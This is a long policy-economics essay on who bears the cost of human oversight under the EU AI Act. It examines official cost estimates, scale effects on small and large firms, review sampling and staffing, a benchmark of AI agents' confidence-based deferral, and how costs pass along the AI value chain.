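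The Commission's totals for the whole economy exclude oversight because, according to a note under the table, it falls on users. The Commission expected high-risk systems to cost suppliers between €100 million and €500 million by 2025. The omission matters because a system has one provider but may have many deployers. Suppose a vendor sells its ranking tool to 200 agencies. The vendor's cost is €6,000 to €7,000, while the agencies together would spend €1 million to €1.6 million a year on oversight at the Commission's rate.

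Both documents also contain assumptions, not findings, about who ultimately pays, and these assumptions are incompatible. Renda and colleagues assumed that developers, deployers and end users would end up sharing compliance costs equally. Commission staff assumed that developers would eventually pass all of their compliance costs on to users.

### The Scrutiny Board's objection

The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the draft impact assessment a negative opinion in December 2020. It objected, among other things, that the draft did not show how large the costs were for the kinds of AI the law would regulate. The Board could not tell whether fixed costs would create "prohibitive barriers" for SMEs. It approved a revised version in March 2021 but kept its reservation about costs. It said staff had not clearly justified their cost levels or given their sources, and told them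 to explain where and why their figures differed from the study's.

Commission staff responded by expanding an annex on methods and adding a passage on small firms. In that passage, they accept that support measures, such as free advice and supervised testing, would not fully offset the costs. The remaining cost could keep some SMEs out of a market, depending on competition there. A page earlier, however, the European Commission answers the Board's question differently, concluding that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs".

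It also reports firms' average annual value added, which is their sales minus what they buy from other businesses. The average is €174,000 for SMEs, €69,000 for firms with fewer than ten employees and €71.6 million for large companies. A supplier's cost of €6,000 to €7,000 is therefore about 4% of value added for the average SME, 9 to 10% for the smallest firms and 0.01% for a large company. A deployer's oversight cost of €5,000 to €8,000 would be 7 to 12% of value added for the smallest firms. The comparison is rough because these averages cover all kinds of business, and a firm that sells or uses high-risk AI may well be larger than average.

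The Commission had a reasonable reply to the argument from size. Most of the fixed cost recurs with each new application, so a large company with ten products pays roughly ten times as much as a start-up with one. Many AI systems are also made to order, and even a large supplier cannot spread the cost of such a system over many customers. The reply is weaker for a standard product such as the CV tool, because a vendor with a thousand customers can recover the cost with a much smaller price increase than a vendor with ten.

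The public consultation of 2020 did little to settle the matter. In their position papers, at least 14% of SMEs and 13% of large companies raised compliance costs. These similar shares are weak evidence that company size made no difference, because only 21 SMEs submitted papers, and 14% of 21 is about three firms.

### The cost of a quality management system

The study's largest figures are for setting up and running a quality management system. They come mostly from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, whom the team interviewed twice. He described a firm with 100 employees that brings one medical device to the EU market. At a workshop, six of eleven respondents judged his estimates the most realistic.

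If this firm has no quality system, it spends €80,000 to €160,000 setting one up. It also pays for an information security system, audits of both systems, and product documentation. The one-off costs total €193,000 to €330,050. Annual costs add €71,400, bringing the first-year total to €264,400 to €401,450.

To estimate the cost for smaller firms, Renda and colleagues split it into a fixed part and a part that grows with staff numbers:

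first-year cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (number of staff ÷ 100)

For a firm without a quality system, the fixed cost is between €167,100 and €235,625, and the variable cost is between €97,300 and €165,825 per 100 employees. The study gives a total of about €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm with 50 employees. For ten employees, the low estimate is €167,100 plus a tenth of €97,300, or about €177,000. The table applies the formula to three sizes of firm, with per-employee costs rounded to the nearest hundred euros.

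| Staff | First year, no quality system | Per employee | First year, system in place | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €176,830–252,208 | €17,700–25,200 | €135,681–167,059 | €13,600–16,700 |
| 50 | €215,750–318,538 | €4,300–6,400 | €159,445–202,233 | €3,200–4,000 |
| 100 | €264,400–401,450 | €2,600–4,000 | €189,150–246,200 | €1,900–2,500 |

In the team's formula, a firm with ten employees and no quality system pays more than six times as much per employee as one with 100. Much of this gap follows from the team's assumptions that half of most set-up and audit costs are fixed and that annual costs are entirely fixed. The team did not observe what firms of different sizes had spent, so the result is weaker evidence that small firms pay most than it appears.

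The annual costs include €62,400 for one full-time employee to keep the quality system up to date. In a firm of ten, that would be a tenth of the workforce. The study mentions that a firm could outsource the job, and a very small one presumably would. Without this item, the low estimate for a firm of ten falls to about €114,000. The gap between small and larger firms narrows a little but remains wide, at €11,400 per employee for small firms and €2,000 for larger ones.

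The study labels the €62,400 "oversight", but the money pays for maintaining procedures and documents, not for anyone to watch an AI system or review its output. A reader who takes it for the cost of human oversight will overstate the study's estimate of that cost eightfold.

The main table of quality-system costs also appears to have its column headings swapped. It lists the high set-up cost under companies that already have a quality system, but the accompanying text gives that cost for companies without one. The table also includes the €62,400 upkeep cost for both groups, although the text describes upkeep as business as usual for companies that already have a system. Excluding upkeep for an established firm with 100 employees would reduce the first-year cost to between €126,750 and €183,800.

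### Which systems need a notified body

Part of this cost is for a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products against EU rules. Most high-risk systems would not need one. Under the European Commission's proposal, providers of systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, would check their own compliance. The exception is remote biometric identification, but even there a provider could do its own checks if it had applied harmonised standards. AI that is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, would go through whatever independent assessment the law on that product already requires. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, broadly keeps this division.

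The vendor of the CV tool can therefore skip the external audits and the document review. For a firm with 100 employees and no quality system, this lowers the first-year cost by €77,000 to €114,000. A ten-person vendor would pay about €130,000 to €185,000. Nearly half of the €130,000 is the salary of the full-time employee who maintains the system.

The study also priced a cheaper independent check, in which a notified body examines a single product for about €23,000 in total. Experts warned the team that notified bodies seldom examine software this way because they lack the expertise and fear liability for defects they miss. The Commission's estimates instead assume an audit of the quality system and a document review.

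The €23,000 included six hours for the notified body to check human oversight. That might be enough to work through a checklist, but not to run the empirical test of overseers at work that Langer, Lazar and Baum describe. If regulators come to expect such tests, the study's figure for checking oversight will be far too low.

### The €400,000 figure

The Center for Data Innovation warned that compliance could cost an SME up to €400,000, which matches the top of the study's range, €401,450. That is the first-year cost for a firm of 100 people with a complex organisation, no quality system and a product that a notified body must assess. "Up to" is accurate, but few SMEs would meet all these conditions. If the firm already has a quality system, the top of the range is €246,200. If it has no quality system but can check its own compliance, the top is about €287,000.

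The European Commission left out the cost of setting up a quality system because it expected firms to have one already. Its section on verification costs explains this expectation for two groups. Manufacturers whose products already undergo independent assessment have a quality system because product law requires one. Commission staff presumed that suppliers of remote biometric identification also have one, reasoning that no customer would risk its reputation on an identification system without proper quality control.

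The argument is convincing for manufacturers, but it does not cover the CV tool's vendor. That vendor needs no notified body, yet the proposal still required providers that check their own compliance to have "robust quality and risk management systems". A young software company is among the firms least likely to have such systems. Renda and colleagues expected SMEs to lack them more often, and thought the one-off cost could deter new entrants from developing high-risk AI. They also cautioned against overstating the effect, because a firm can reuse its quality system for later products.

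Some companies told the team they might avoid regulated AI altogether. These companies would spend nothing on compliance, so a low total cost could partly reflect products that nobody developed. The study did not estimate the losses from those undeveloped products or from sales delayed while a company waits for certification.

In their short 2021 analysis *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticised the Center for overlooking that the study and the impact assessment are separate sources. Commission staff had deliberately interpreted some of the study's figures differently and excluded some categories of cost. The distinction is correct and explains how both sides could cite official numbers, but it does not justify the exclusions, which the Scrutiny Board had asked staff to explain.

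The Center's estimate for the whole economy is harder to defend. Mueller's report put the cost at €31 billion over five years. The study's upper projections for 2021 to 2025 add up to the same amount, but they assume that the law covers every AI system and that companies are not already doing any of the required work. Other projections in the study assume that 10% of systems are high-risk and that companies would do part of the work anyway, and these total €2.4 billion over five years, or €4.4 billion with independent assessments.

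A sentence in the study's conclusion may have encouraged the higher reading by giving the compliance cost as roughly 17% of total AI investment. That figure is for a single system that falls under the rules and whose maker does not already meet any of the requirements. The study projects that compliance for high-risk systems would cost about 1% of all AI investment in the EU in 2025, excluding the cost of independent assessments.

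The critics have a stronger case about individual small vendors than about Europe's economy. A start-up without a quality system faces a cost that the Commission's headline figure of €6,000 to €7,000 does not include. But very little of that cost comes from human oversight, so relaxing Articles 14 and 26 would barely reduce it.

### Evidence since 2021

Later contributions have added more argument than data. DIGITALEUROPE's figure of hundreds of thousands of euros for a 50-worker manufacturer is in line with the study's estimate for a firm of that size. Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that compliance costs and potential fines fall disproportionately on American companies because they are the EU's leading suppliers of AI models and systems. She writes for ITIF, the think tank affiliated with the Center for Data Innovation.

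None of these figures measures what companies spend under the oversight duties, because the duties have not taken effect. Companies have already spent money preparing, but the evidence for this is mostly testimony, such as Soeder's. Even a reliable survey of preparation costs would miss most of the cost of oversight, since deployers do not yet have to assign anyone to it.

Experience with the GDPR suggests how far such forecasts can miss. Renda and colleagues cite a 2013 forecast that data protection reform would cost the average SME between €3,000 and €7,200 a year. In a 2019 survey they also cite, 51% of small businesses reported spending between €1,000 and €50,000 on compliance, and another 18% reported spending more than €50,000. The comparison is loose, because the forecast is an annual average and the survey figures are what firms said they had spent. But it gives reason to doubt that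 official forecasts always err on the high side, as the Commission suggested its own AI figures did when it called them a "theoretical maximum".

In 2021 the European Commission proposed a provisional list of indicators for judging whether the Act works, including serious incidents, product recalls, AI investment and the share of SMEs using AI. The list has no indicator for what providers or deployers spend on compliance or how many hours their staff spend on oversight.

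## Cost per system and cost per decision

The official estimate of €7,764 for overseeing one system ignores volume. A short formula separates the part of the cost that depends on the number of decisions from the part that does not:

yearly cost = F + N × r × t × w

F is the fixed cost of oversight, N is the number of decisions a year, and r is the review rate, the share of outputs that a person checks. The time one review takes is t, and w is what an hour of the reviewer's time costs the employer. Dividing by N gives the average cost per decision:

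cost per decision = F ÷ N + r × t × w

The fixed cost per decision, F ÷ N, falls as a firm makes more decisions. The review cost per decision, r × t × w, is the same for small and large firms if they review the same share of decisions, take the same time over each review and pay reviewers the same wage. The claim that small firms pay most is therefore strongest where F is large and people do little review.

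### A worked example

This example uses assumed numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Oversight has a fixed cost of €50,000 a year, a review takes six minutes, and a reviewer costs €32 an hour, so each review costs €3.20. A recruitment agency's software ranks 2,000 applicants a year, and a staffing group's software ranks 2 million.

| Review rate | Agency, per year | Agency, per decision | Group, per year | Group, per decision | Ratio per decision |
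|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €56,400 | €28.20 | €6,450,000 | €3.23 | 9 to 1 |
| 5% | €50,320 | €25.16 | €370,000 | €0.19 | 136 to 1 |
| 0% | €50,000 | €25.00 | €50,000 | €0.03 | 1,000 to 1 |

Cutting the review rate from 100% to 5% saves the agency €6,080 a year, about a tenth of its bill, and saves the group €6.08 million, or 94%. The ratio of the agency's cost per decision to the group's rises from about nine to 136. A lawmaker who relaxed the review requirement to help small firms would give nearly all of the savings to large ones. The agency would gain more from anything that lowered F, such as a published standard or a ready-made procedure.

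Fixed costs and review costs are equal at 15,625 reviews a year, which is €50,000 divided by €3.20. The agency would not reach that number even if its consultants read every CV. The group passes it at a review rate below 1%.

The ratios depend heavily on the assumed fixed cost. If F were €5,000, the agency would pay less than twice as much per decision as the group under full review, and about 16 times as much at a 5% review rate. The group may also have more than one system, and the Commission points out that fixed costs recur with each application. If the group spreads its 2 million decisions over ten systems and pays €50,000 for each system, its cost at a 5% review rate rises from €0.19 to €0.41 per decision. The gap narrows, but it is still about 61 to 1.

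Whether a firm can afford €25 per decision depends on what the decision is worth. A small bank could add it to the cost of a mortgage without much trouble, but a lender that makes €200 loans could not, and would have to find more customers, drop the software or leave the business.

### Sampling and rare errors

For some systems, full review is impossible. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) criticised the draft Act in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, arguing that AI systems often produce too many outputs for people to evaluate each one, so oversight has to rely on representative samples. But in some uses the most important outcomes are rare, and a sample may not contain any.

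If one output in 1,000 is seriously wrong and a reviewer recognises every error, a firm needs to check about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This number hardly depends on how many decisions the firm makes. At €3.20 a review, the sample costs €9,600, and the group can reach it by reviewing 0.15% of its decisions. The agency makes 2,000 decisions a year, so it would have to read every CV for eighteen months. If it reviewed 5% instead, or 100 CVs a year, it would have less than a 10% chance of seeing an error in a given year.

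The cost of reviewing a sample to find out whether a system has a fault is therefore much like a fixed cost, although the money pays for reviewers' time. Two firms with the same 5% review rate may formally comply equally well while one learns far more about its system than the other. The agency could narrow that gap if its vendor collected errors from all its customers.

Reviewing a sample also leaves most individual mistakes uncorrected. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the group's software makes about 2,000 serious errors a year, and a 5% sample would include about 100 of them. The other 1,900 applicants benefit only if the group finds the cause and rechecks their cases. Kretschmer and colleagues conclude that human oversight is useful only for problems that recur systematically, and only if somebody notices the pattern. They add that in some uses people react too slowly to prevent the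 harm. Their conclusion is too strong where the law or the firm requires approval before each output takes effect, as with biometric matches.

### Reviewers come in whole people

The formula prices review by the minute, but a firm has to employ reviewers, who need training, take holidays and fall ill. Full review would take the agency 200 hours a year, roughly an eighth of a full-time job in Germany. An existing consultant could do it, but the agency would need to train a second one to cover absences. For biometric matches, the two-person rule requires at least two reviewers regardless of absences.

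The mismatch is greatest where somebody has to be ready to stop a system at any hour, as a hospital might require for software that monitors patients. Covering one post day and night takes 8,766 hours a year. Soon's *How many people does one 24/7 post need?*, a page from a vendor of scheduling software, divides this by the hours an average employee is available after public holidays, leave, sickness and training. For 2026, this gives 4.47 people in the United States, 5.3 in Germany and 6.15 in France. These figures are probably too low for many employers, because Soon assumes only the legal minimum of annual leave and a deliberately small allowance for training.

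At €32 an hour on duty, the post costs about €280,000 a year before any pay for absences. That adds €140 per decision for a system that makes 2,000 decisions a year, and €0.14 for one that makes 2 million. The agency avoids this cost because a CV tool does not need a person on call at night, but a small company that sells remote patient monitoring might have to pay it.

Small teams also spend more of their time idle when cases arrive unpredictably and need a quick answer. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a rule for how many staff such a service needs. *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017) credits the original studies to Erlang and Jagerman and the formal version to Halfin and Whitt. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, give the square-root rule as

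staff = R + β × √R

R is the workload, meaning the average number of reviewers who would be busy if there were always enough of them. The extra staff, β × √R, cover random peaks in demand, and choosing a higher β shortens waits. The formula uses a square root because the typical random fluctuation grows with the square root of the workload, so a hundredfold rise in workload increases it only tenfold.

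If each review takes six minutes and β is 1, a firm that receives ten cases an hour has a workload of 1 and needs two reviewers under the rule, who are busy half the time. A firm that receives 1,000 cases an hour has a workload of 100 and needs 110 reviewers, who are busy 91% of the time. Idle time raises the small firm's labour cost from €3.20 to €6.40 per review, but the large firm's only to €3.52. In the standard model of such a queue, the large firm's customers also wait less, about nine seconds on average compared with two minutes at the small firm.

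So larger scale lowers even the part of the cost that looked the same for everyone, though by a factor of less than two in this example. The advantage continues to grow with volume. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) states that under this rule, utilisation approaches 100% while the average wait becomes negligible.

Small firms could gain much of the same advantage by sharing reviewers. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues compare separate queues, each with one server, with a single queue that feeds all the servers. With separate queues, one person may sit idle while cases pile up for another, which cannot happen with a shared queue. A hundred firms, each with a workload of 1, would need 200 reviewers if each hired its own, and 110 if they used a common service. The saving depends on any reviewer being able to handle any firm's cases, which is plausible for credit card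 applications but less so for hiring, where the reviewer has to know what the employer wants. Each deployer would also still have to make sure that the shared staff had the competence and authority that Article 26 requires.

Unlike the basic formula, the rule matters only when somebody is waiting for the answer, as at a shop till or in an emergency department. The recruitment agency can let CVs collect until Friday and read them in one sitting, with no idle time. The rule also assumes that cases arrive independently. A faulty software update that sends thousands of doubtful outputs to reviewers on the same morning would overwhelm a team with only 10% spare capacity.

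### How much review a system needs

A firm that wants to review a smaller share of its AI outputs has to know which ones it can safely leave unreviewed. Some AI systems make this easier than others, and the difference can add hours of review without showing up in the systems' accuracy scores. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps.

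The task was a clinical audit. An agent received a patient's record and a question, for example whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It had to find the evidence, apply the medical standard and answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". It also had to state its confidence as a percentage. The researchers then set a confidence threshold for each agent. Answers at or above it counted as final, and those below it would go to a human reviewer.

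Reliability in this set-up is a weighted average:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of reviewers

The team had 750 cases with known correct answers. It used 375 to choose each agent's threshold and kept the other 375 to test the result. An agent passed if the evidence supported a combined reliability of at least 76% with 95% confidence, under an assumed success rate for the reviewers.

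Without human review, 72.8% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 72.5% from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were correct. To reach the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, while chance would give 50%. Among the answers that needed no review, about 84% of Claude Sonnet 5's were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

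At €3.20 a review, the gap of 9.6 percentage points is worth about €0.31 per decision, or €614 a year for a firm with 2,000 decisions and €614,400 for one with 2 million. The €3.20 assumes six minutes at €32 an hour, which is low for a clinician who has to read a patient's record. If a review took half an hour at €60 an hour, the gap would be worth €5,760 a year to the small firm and €5.76 million to the large one.

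A firm has to discover the gap before it can save the money, which again favours large firms. A test like this one needs hundreds of cases whose correct answers are known. If establishing each answer took only six minutes, the length of a review, 750 cases would cost €2,400, about four times what the small firm would save in a year by choosing the better agent. The cases would also make up more than a third of the small firm's annual decisions. The large firm would recover the cost of the test in less than two days. A small firm would need the vendor or a public body to run the test and publish the result.

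The review rate also rises steeply with the reliability target. The table gives the share of cases that four of the agents sent to reviewers at three target levels.

| Agent | 71% target | 76% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% (did not pass) | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |

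A target of 76% still allows almost one wrong answer in four, which few hospitals would accept for anything important. At 85%, every agent needed more than 90% of its cases reviewed. Gemini-3.1-Pro did badly because it used only five different confidence values, so at the higher targets no threshold was available between allowing too many errors and sending every case to review.

The same coarseness makes comparisons at a single target unreliable, as Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge. Two other agents, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate on their own, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. But Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax only 33.9%, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen was much stricter than necessary. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 also depends on what counts as success. When the team required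 a sound procedure as well as a correct answer, GPT-5.4 needed review of 46.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 needed review of 41.6%, which reduced the gap by almost half.

No clinician reviewed anything in this study. The agents' answers were real, but the researchers assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases they received, and then varied that figure:

| Assumed success of reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gap in points |
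|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 27.2 |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 9.6 |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% | 1.6 |

The choice of agent would hardly matter if reviewers were perfect, but it would matter almost three times as much as in the main result if they were right 80% of the time. Automation bias, as in the mammogram experiment, is some reason to expect reviewer accuracy at the lower end of this range. The cases that reach a reviewer may also be harder than average, since they are the ones the agent was least confident about.

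The lead authors work for Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data and evaluations to AI developers, and an overlapping team built the set of clinical cases. The company stands to gain if buyers decide they need such tests. That is a reason for others to repeat the result on different tasks, though the main finding, that equally accurate systems can need different amounts of review, does not favour any particular product. Chatrath and colleagues did not measure how long a review takes or what it costs, and they name both as work for future studies.

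### The time and skill of the reviewer

Time per review varies with what the reviewer has to read. A CV and a score fit on one screen, but the record of an AI agent's work may run to dozens of steps, and the final output may look sound even if an early step was wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of such agents, annotated by an AI model. In the median run, the error entered 18% of the way through and became visible only much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. A reviewer could miss both the error and this evidence by reading only the last page, and reading the whole record will take far more than six minutes.

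The wage is just as uncertain. Kretschmer and colleagues think oversight may work well enough only when experts in the field do it. These experts have other valuable work to do, and checking an algorithm's output is dull at best. A hospital that assigns a radiologist to review AI readings gives up the scans the radiologist would otherwise have read, and that loss is part of w even if the salary bill stays the same.

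Longer reviews and better-paid reviewers raise the cost for everyone but narrow the relative gap between small and large firms. If each review in the worked example cost €30 instead of €3.20, full review would cost the agency €55 per decision and the staffing group €30.03. The ratio would fall from 9 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. The group's yearly bill would be about €60 million, which gives large companies a strong reason to argue for sampling.

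A firm can also change how much good work a reviewer does in an hour. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested two ways to do this, clearer instructions and higher pay. They recruited 307 people online and showed each of them 100 photographs of building entrances. For each photograph, participants decided whether a wheelchair user could get in without meeting a barrier.

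One group received a general standard that wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help. Another received detailed rules: no steps, a doorstep of no more than two centimetres, and a handrail on any ramp. A third received an incomplete version of the rules. Half the participants in each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of a basic payment of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

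People with the detailed rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% of the time for those with the incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with the general standard. They took 2.95 seconds per photograph, about 0.4 seconds longer than people with the standard. The bonus had a much smaller effect on accuracy, raising the average from 78.2% to 80.1%, while the time per photograph rose by 27%.

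At €32 an hour, the detailed rules add about €3.50 in working time per 1,000 photographs and prevent 107 errors, or roughly 3 cents per error. The bonus adds about €6 in working time and prevents 19 errors, or 31 cents per error, not counting the bonus itself. Laux and colleagues also found the rules more cost-efficient, excluding the cost of writing the rules, which the study did not measure. A firm pays that cost once, so it belongs to F. Half-finished rules seem to be a poor compromise, since they slowed people down about as much as the full set and barely improved their accuracy.

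Accuracy improved most for entrances that had a barrier, where people most often went wrong. It rose from 60% under the standard to 76% under the rules. If the same holds for oversight, clear instructions would help most with noticing problems, which is what firms pay reviewers to do.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to human oversight of AI. The participants labelled photographs without seeing a machine's answer, so automation bias could not affect their work. The researchers also judged answers by the same detailed rules that one group had received, which gave that group an advantage. In a field such as medicine, a general standard may work better than a rule because it lets experts use what they know.

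Still, a gain of ten percentage points in reviewers' accuracy could save a lot of money. In the clinical audit, raising the assumed success of reviewers from 80% to 90% cut GPT-5.4's review rate from 68.8% to 39.2%. At €3.20 a review, that saves €1,894 a year for a firm with 2,000 decisions and about €1.9 million for one with 2 million. If better instructions produced this gain in accuracy and cost €5,000 to write, the small firm would need more than two and a half years to recover the money, and the large firm about a day.

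## How the cost moves from developers to deployers, staff and the public

A staffing group that paid €6.4 million a year for people to review two million applicants would try to recover the money, perhaps by raising its fees or pushing its reviewers to work faster. Whatever it failed to recover would reduce its profit. Economics has a standard account of how such a cost is divided in the simplest case, where every unit sold incurs it and no single firm can set the price.

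### A cost on every unit

The division depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to price. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers expand when they receive 1% more. With both written as positive numbers,

buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

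Sellers bear the rest. Whoever has better alternatives reacts more strongly to price and so pays less.

Suppose recruitment agencies charge employers €40 to screen an applicant, and a new rule adds a review costing €3.20. If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, employers bear 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, of the cost. The price rises by €2.40 to €42.40. After paying the reviewer, agencies keep €39.20, €0.80 less than before. The 6% higher price leads employers to buy 6% less screening. Agencies receive 2% less and, with an elasticity of 3, offer 6% less, which matches the fall in demand. If the elasticities were swapped, employers would bear €0.80 of the cost and agencies €2.40.

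In this model, the market determines who bears the cost, whichever party the law requires to supply the reviewers. If employers had to supply them, the agencies' price would fall to €39.20, and employers would again pay €42.40 in total. Articles 14 and 26 determine only who does the work and who answers to the regulator.

These elasticities are invented. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) forecast that demand for some of the AI products affected by the draft Act would be fairly inelastic, which would put most of a per-unit cost on buyers. They also pointed out that compliance may make a product less useful as well as more expensive. For example, an employer who has to wait for a reviewer is worse off even if the agency's fee stays the same.

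Customers outside Europe could pay for some of the design work. Siegmann and Anderljung expected multinational companies to sell certain EU-compliant products worldwide, because maintaining two versions is expensive. But they did not include human oversight among the requirements they thought most likely to spread this way, and even if it did spread, the hours of a reviewer in Munich would still be a European cost.

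Until the Act's oversight duties apply, nobody can measure the share of their cost that firms pass on. A good measurement would compare the prices of affected and unaffected products before and after December 2027. It would also need data on reviewers' pay and hours.

### A fixed cost

A fixed cost, by contrast, need not raise prices. Suppose a software vendor charges 100 agencies €3,000 each and makes a profit of €80,000 a year. A new procedure then costs it €50,000 a year, regardless of how many customers it has. This lowers profit by €50,000 at any price the vendor might charge, so if €3,000 was the most profitable price before, it still is. The vendor keeps its price, and its owners bear the cost as their profit falls to €30,000.

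A rival with a profit of €40,000 would lose €10,000 a year under the same rule and would eventually close. Its customers would have one fewer vendor to choose from, and the remaining vendors might then be able to raise their prices. Weaker competition can therefore leave buyers paying for a fixed cost too, but later and by an amount that is hard to predict.

The official assumptions about who pays fit this theory poorly. The Commission assumed that suppliers would eventually pass on the full cost. In a competitive market, this requires either that buyers never cut their purchases when prices rise or that sellers would leave the market rather than absorb any of the cost. The cost it estimated for suppliers is also fixed, so a vendor that stays in the market has no immediate reason to pass it on. Renda and colleagues assumed that developers, deployers and end users would bear equal shares,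 which would be right only by coincidence.

### From the lab to the firm that builds on its model

Many AI products are built on a general-purpose model from a large lab such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The lab usually has no Article 14 duty for a customer's high-risk product, because the customer is the provider. A customer can be the provider without altering the lab's software. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a company that sends a general-purpose system a job description and a batch of CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons.

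Casual use is harder to classify. A company might give all its employees a general assistant, and some human resources staff might use it to compare candidates' skills and degrees while still ranking them by hand. Schnurr considers it unclear whether that company has become a provider. A low threshold for counting as a provider would give a provider's duties to many deployers, including small firms that thought they were buying office software. AI agents complicate this because an agent with access to a company's systems may contribute to a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it.

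When a customer takes over as provider, the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires the original provider to give it documentation, technical access and, where relevant, information about known limitations and failure modes. This information could save a small vendor a lot of money. For example, if the lab already knows that its model misreads career breaks, the vendor does not have to pay to find that out.

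A lab can escape this duty with a single sentence in its terms that clearly rules out high-risk use. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) come close for medicine, since the company says its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether such wording is clear enough. A lab would have more trouble using this exemption for hiring tools if its policies allow them on condition that a person reviews the results, as Anthropic's do.

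Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI model, tool or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. In March 2026, parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to the developers of such models and to make breaches punishable, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (2026). The adopted article lists AI models among the inputs it covers but does not itself set a penalty. It also lets the parties settle the details of each agreement, so a ten-person vendor will probably have to accept the model developer's standard terms.

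Stronger duties on suppliers could backfire. Schnurr's companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), warns that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk providers if they consider the duty to share information uncertain or excessive. Patients would then go without medical tools that might otherwise have been built. The parties that need to share information may also have no contract with each other. A vendor that reaches a model through a cloud service has a contract with the cloud company and perhaps none with the model's developer, and the operator of a search engine that an AI agent uses may not know that the search engine has become part of a high-risk system. CERRE published both papers in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and Microsoft is itself a supplier of this kind.

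Responsibility can move again after the sale. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. It then feeds the tool attendance records and performance reviews to assess existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider and require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. It is less clear whether lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu would count as a substantial modification.

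Who pays for later assessments depends largely on which changes the vendor anticipated in its first one. A vendor that assesses a wide range of uses pays more at the start but spares its customers later assessments. A narrow assessment saves the vendor money by leaving the risk with its customers. Schnurr also suggests that official guidance should list changes to human oversight as changes that may alter a system's risk. An agency that halved its reviewers' hours might then have to consider whether it had become a provider.

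### What the labs' contracts require

The labs usually have no Article 14 duty for these products, but their contracts require customers to provide human review. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a "qualified person must meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before the customer acts on it or gives it to someone as advice. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience and the authority to change the result, and "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of what follows. The requirement covers credit, insurance, public benefits and several other fields. In employment, it applies to screening, ranking and rejecting candidates.

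Anthropic has widened this requirement. Its 2025 *Usage policy update* limited it to outputs that reach consumers, excluding dealings between businesses. The requirement now covers a tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter, which might previously have been exempt. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*.

The AI Act sets no general review rate, but Anthropic in effect requires human review of every recommendation of the types it lists. In the worked example, reviewing every applicant instead of 5% costs the staffing group an extra €6.08 million a year. If the group's software ran on Anthropic's model, that cost could come from a contract rather than the Act, except where Article 22 of the GDPR already required the reviews.

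Anthropic waives prior review for some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, where the law permits. These include paying an insurance claim and granting a public benefit, but not offering a loan or a job. If a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year and grants 70% of them in full, the waiver reduces its reviews to 30,000. At €3.20 per review, the annual cost falls from €320,000 to €96,000. Anyone whose claim the software would refuse or reduce still gets a review.

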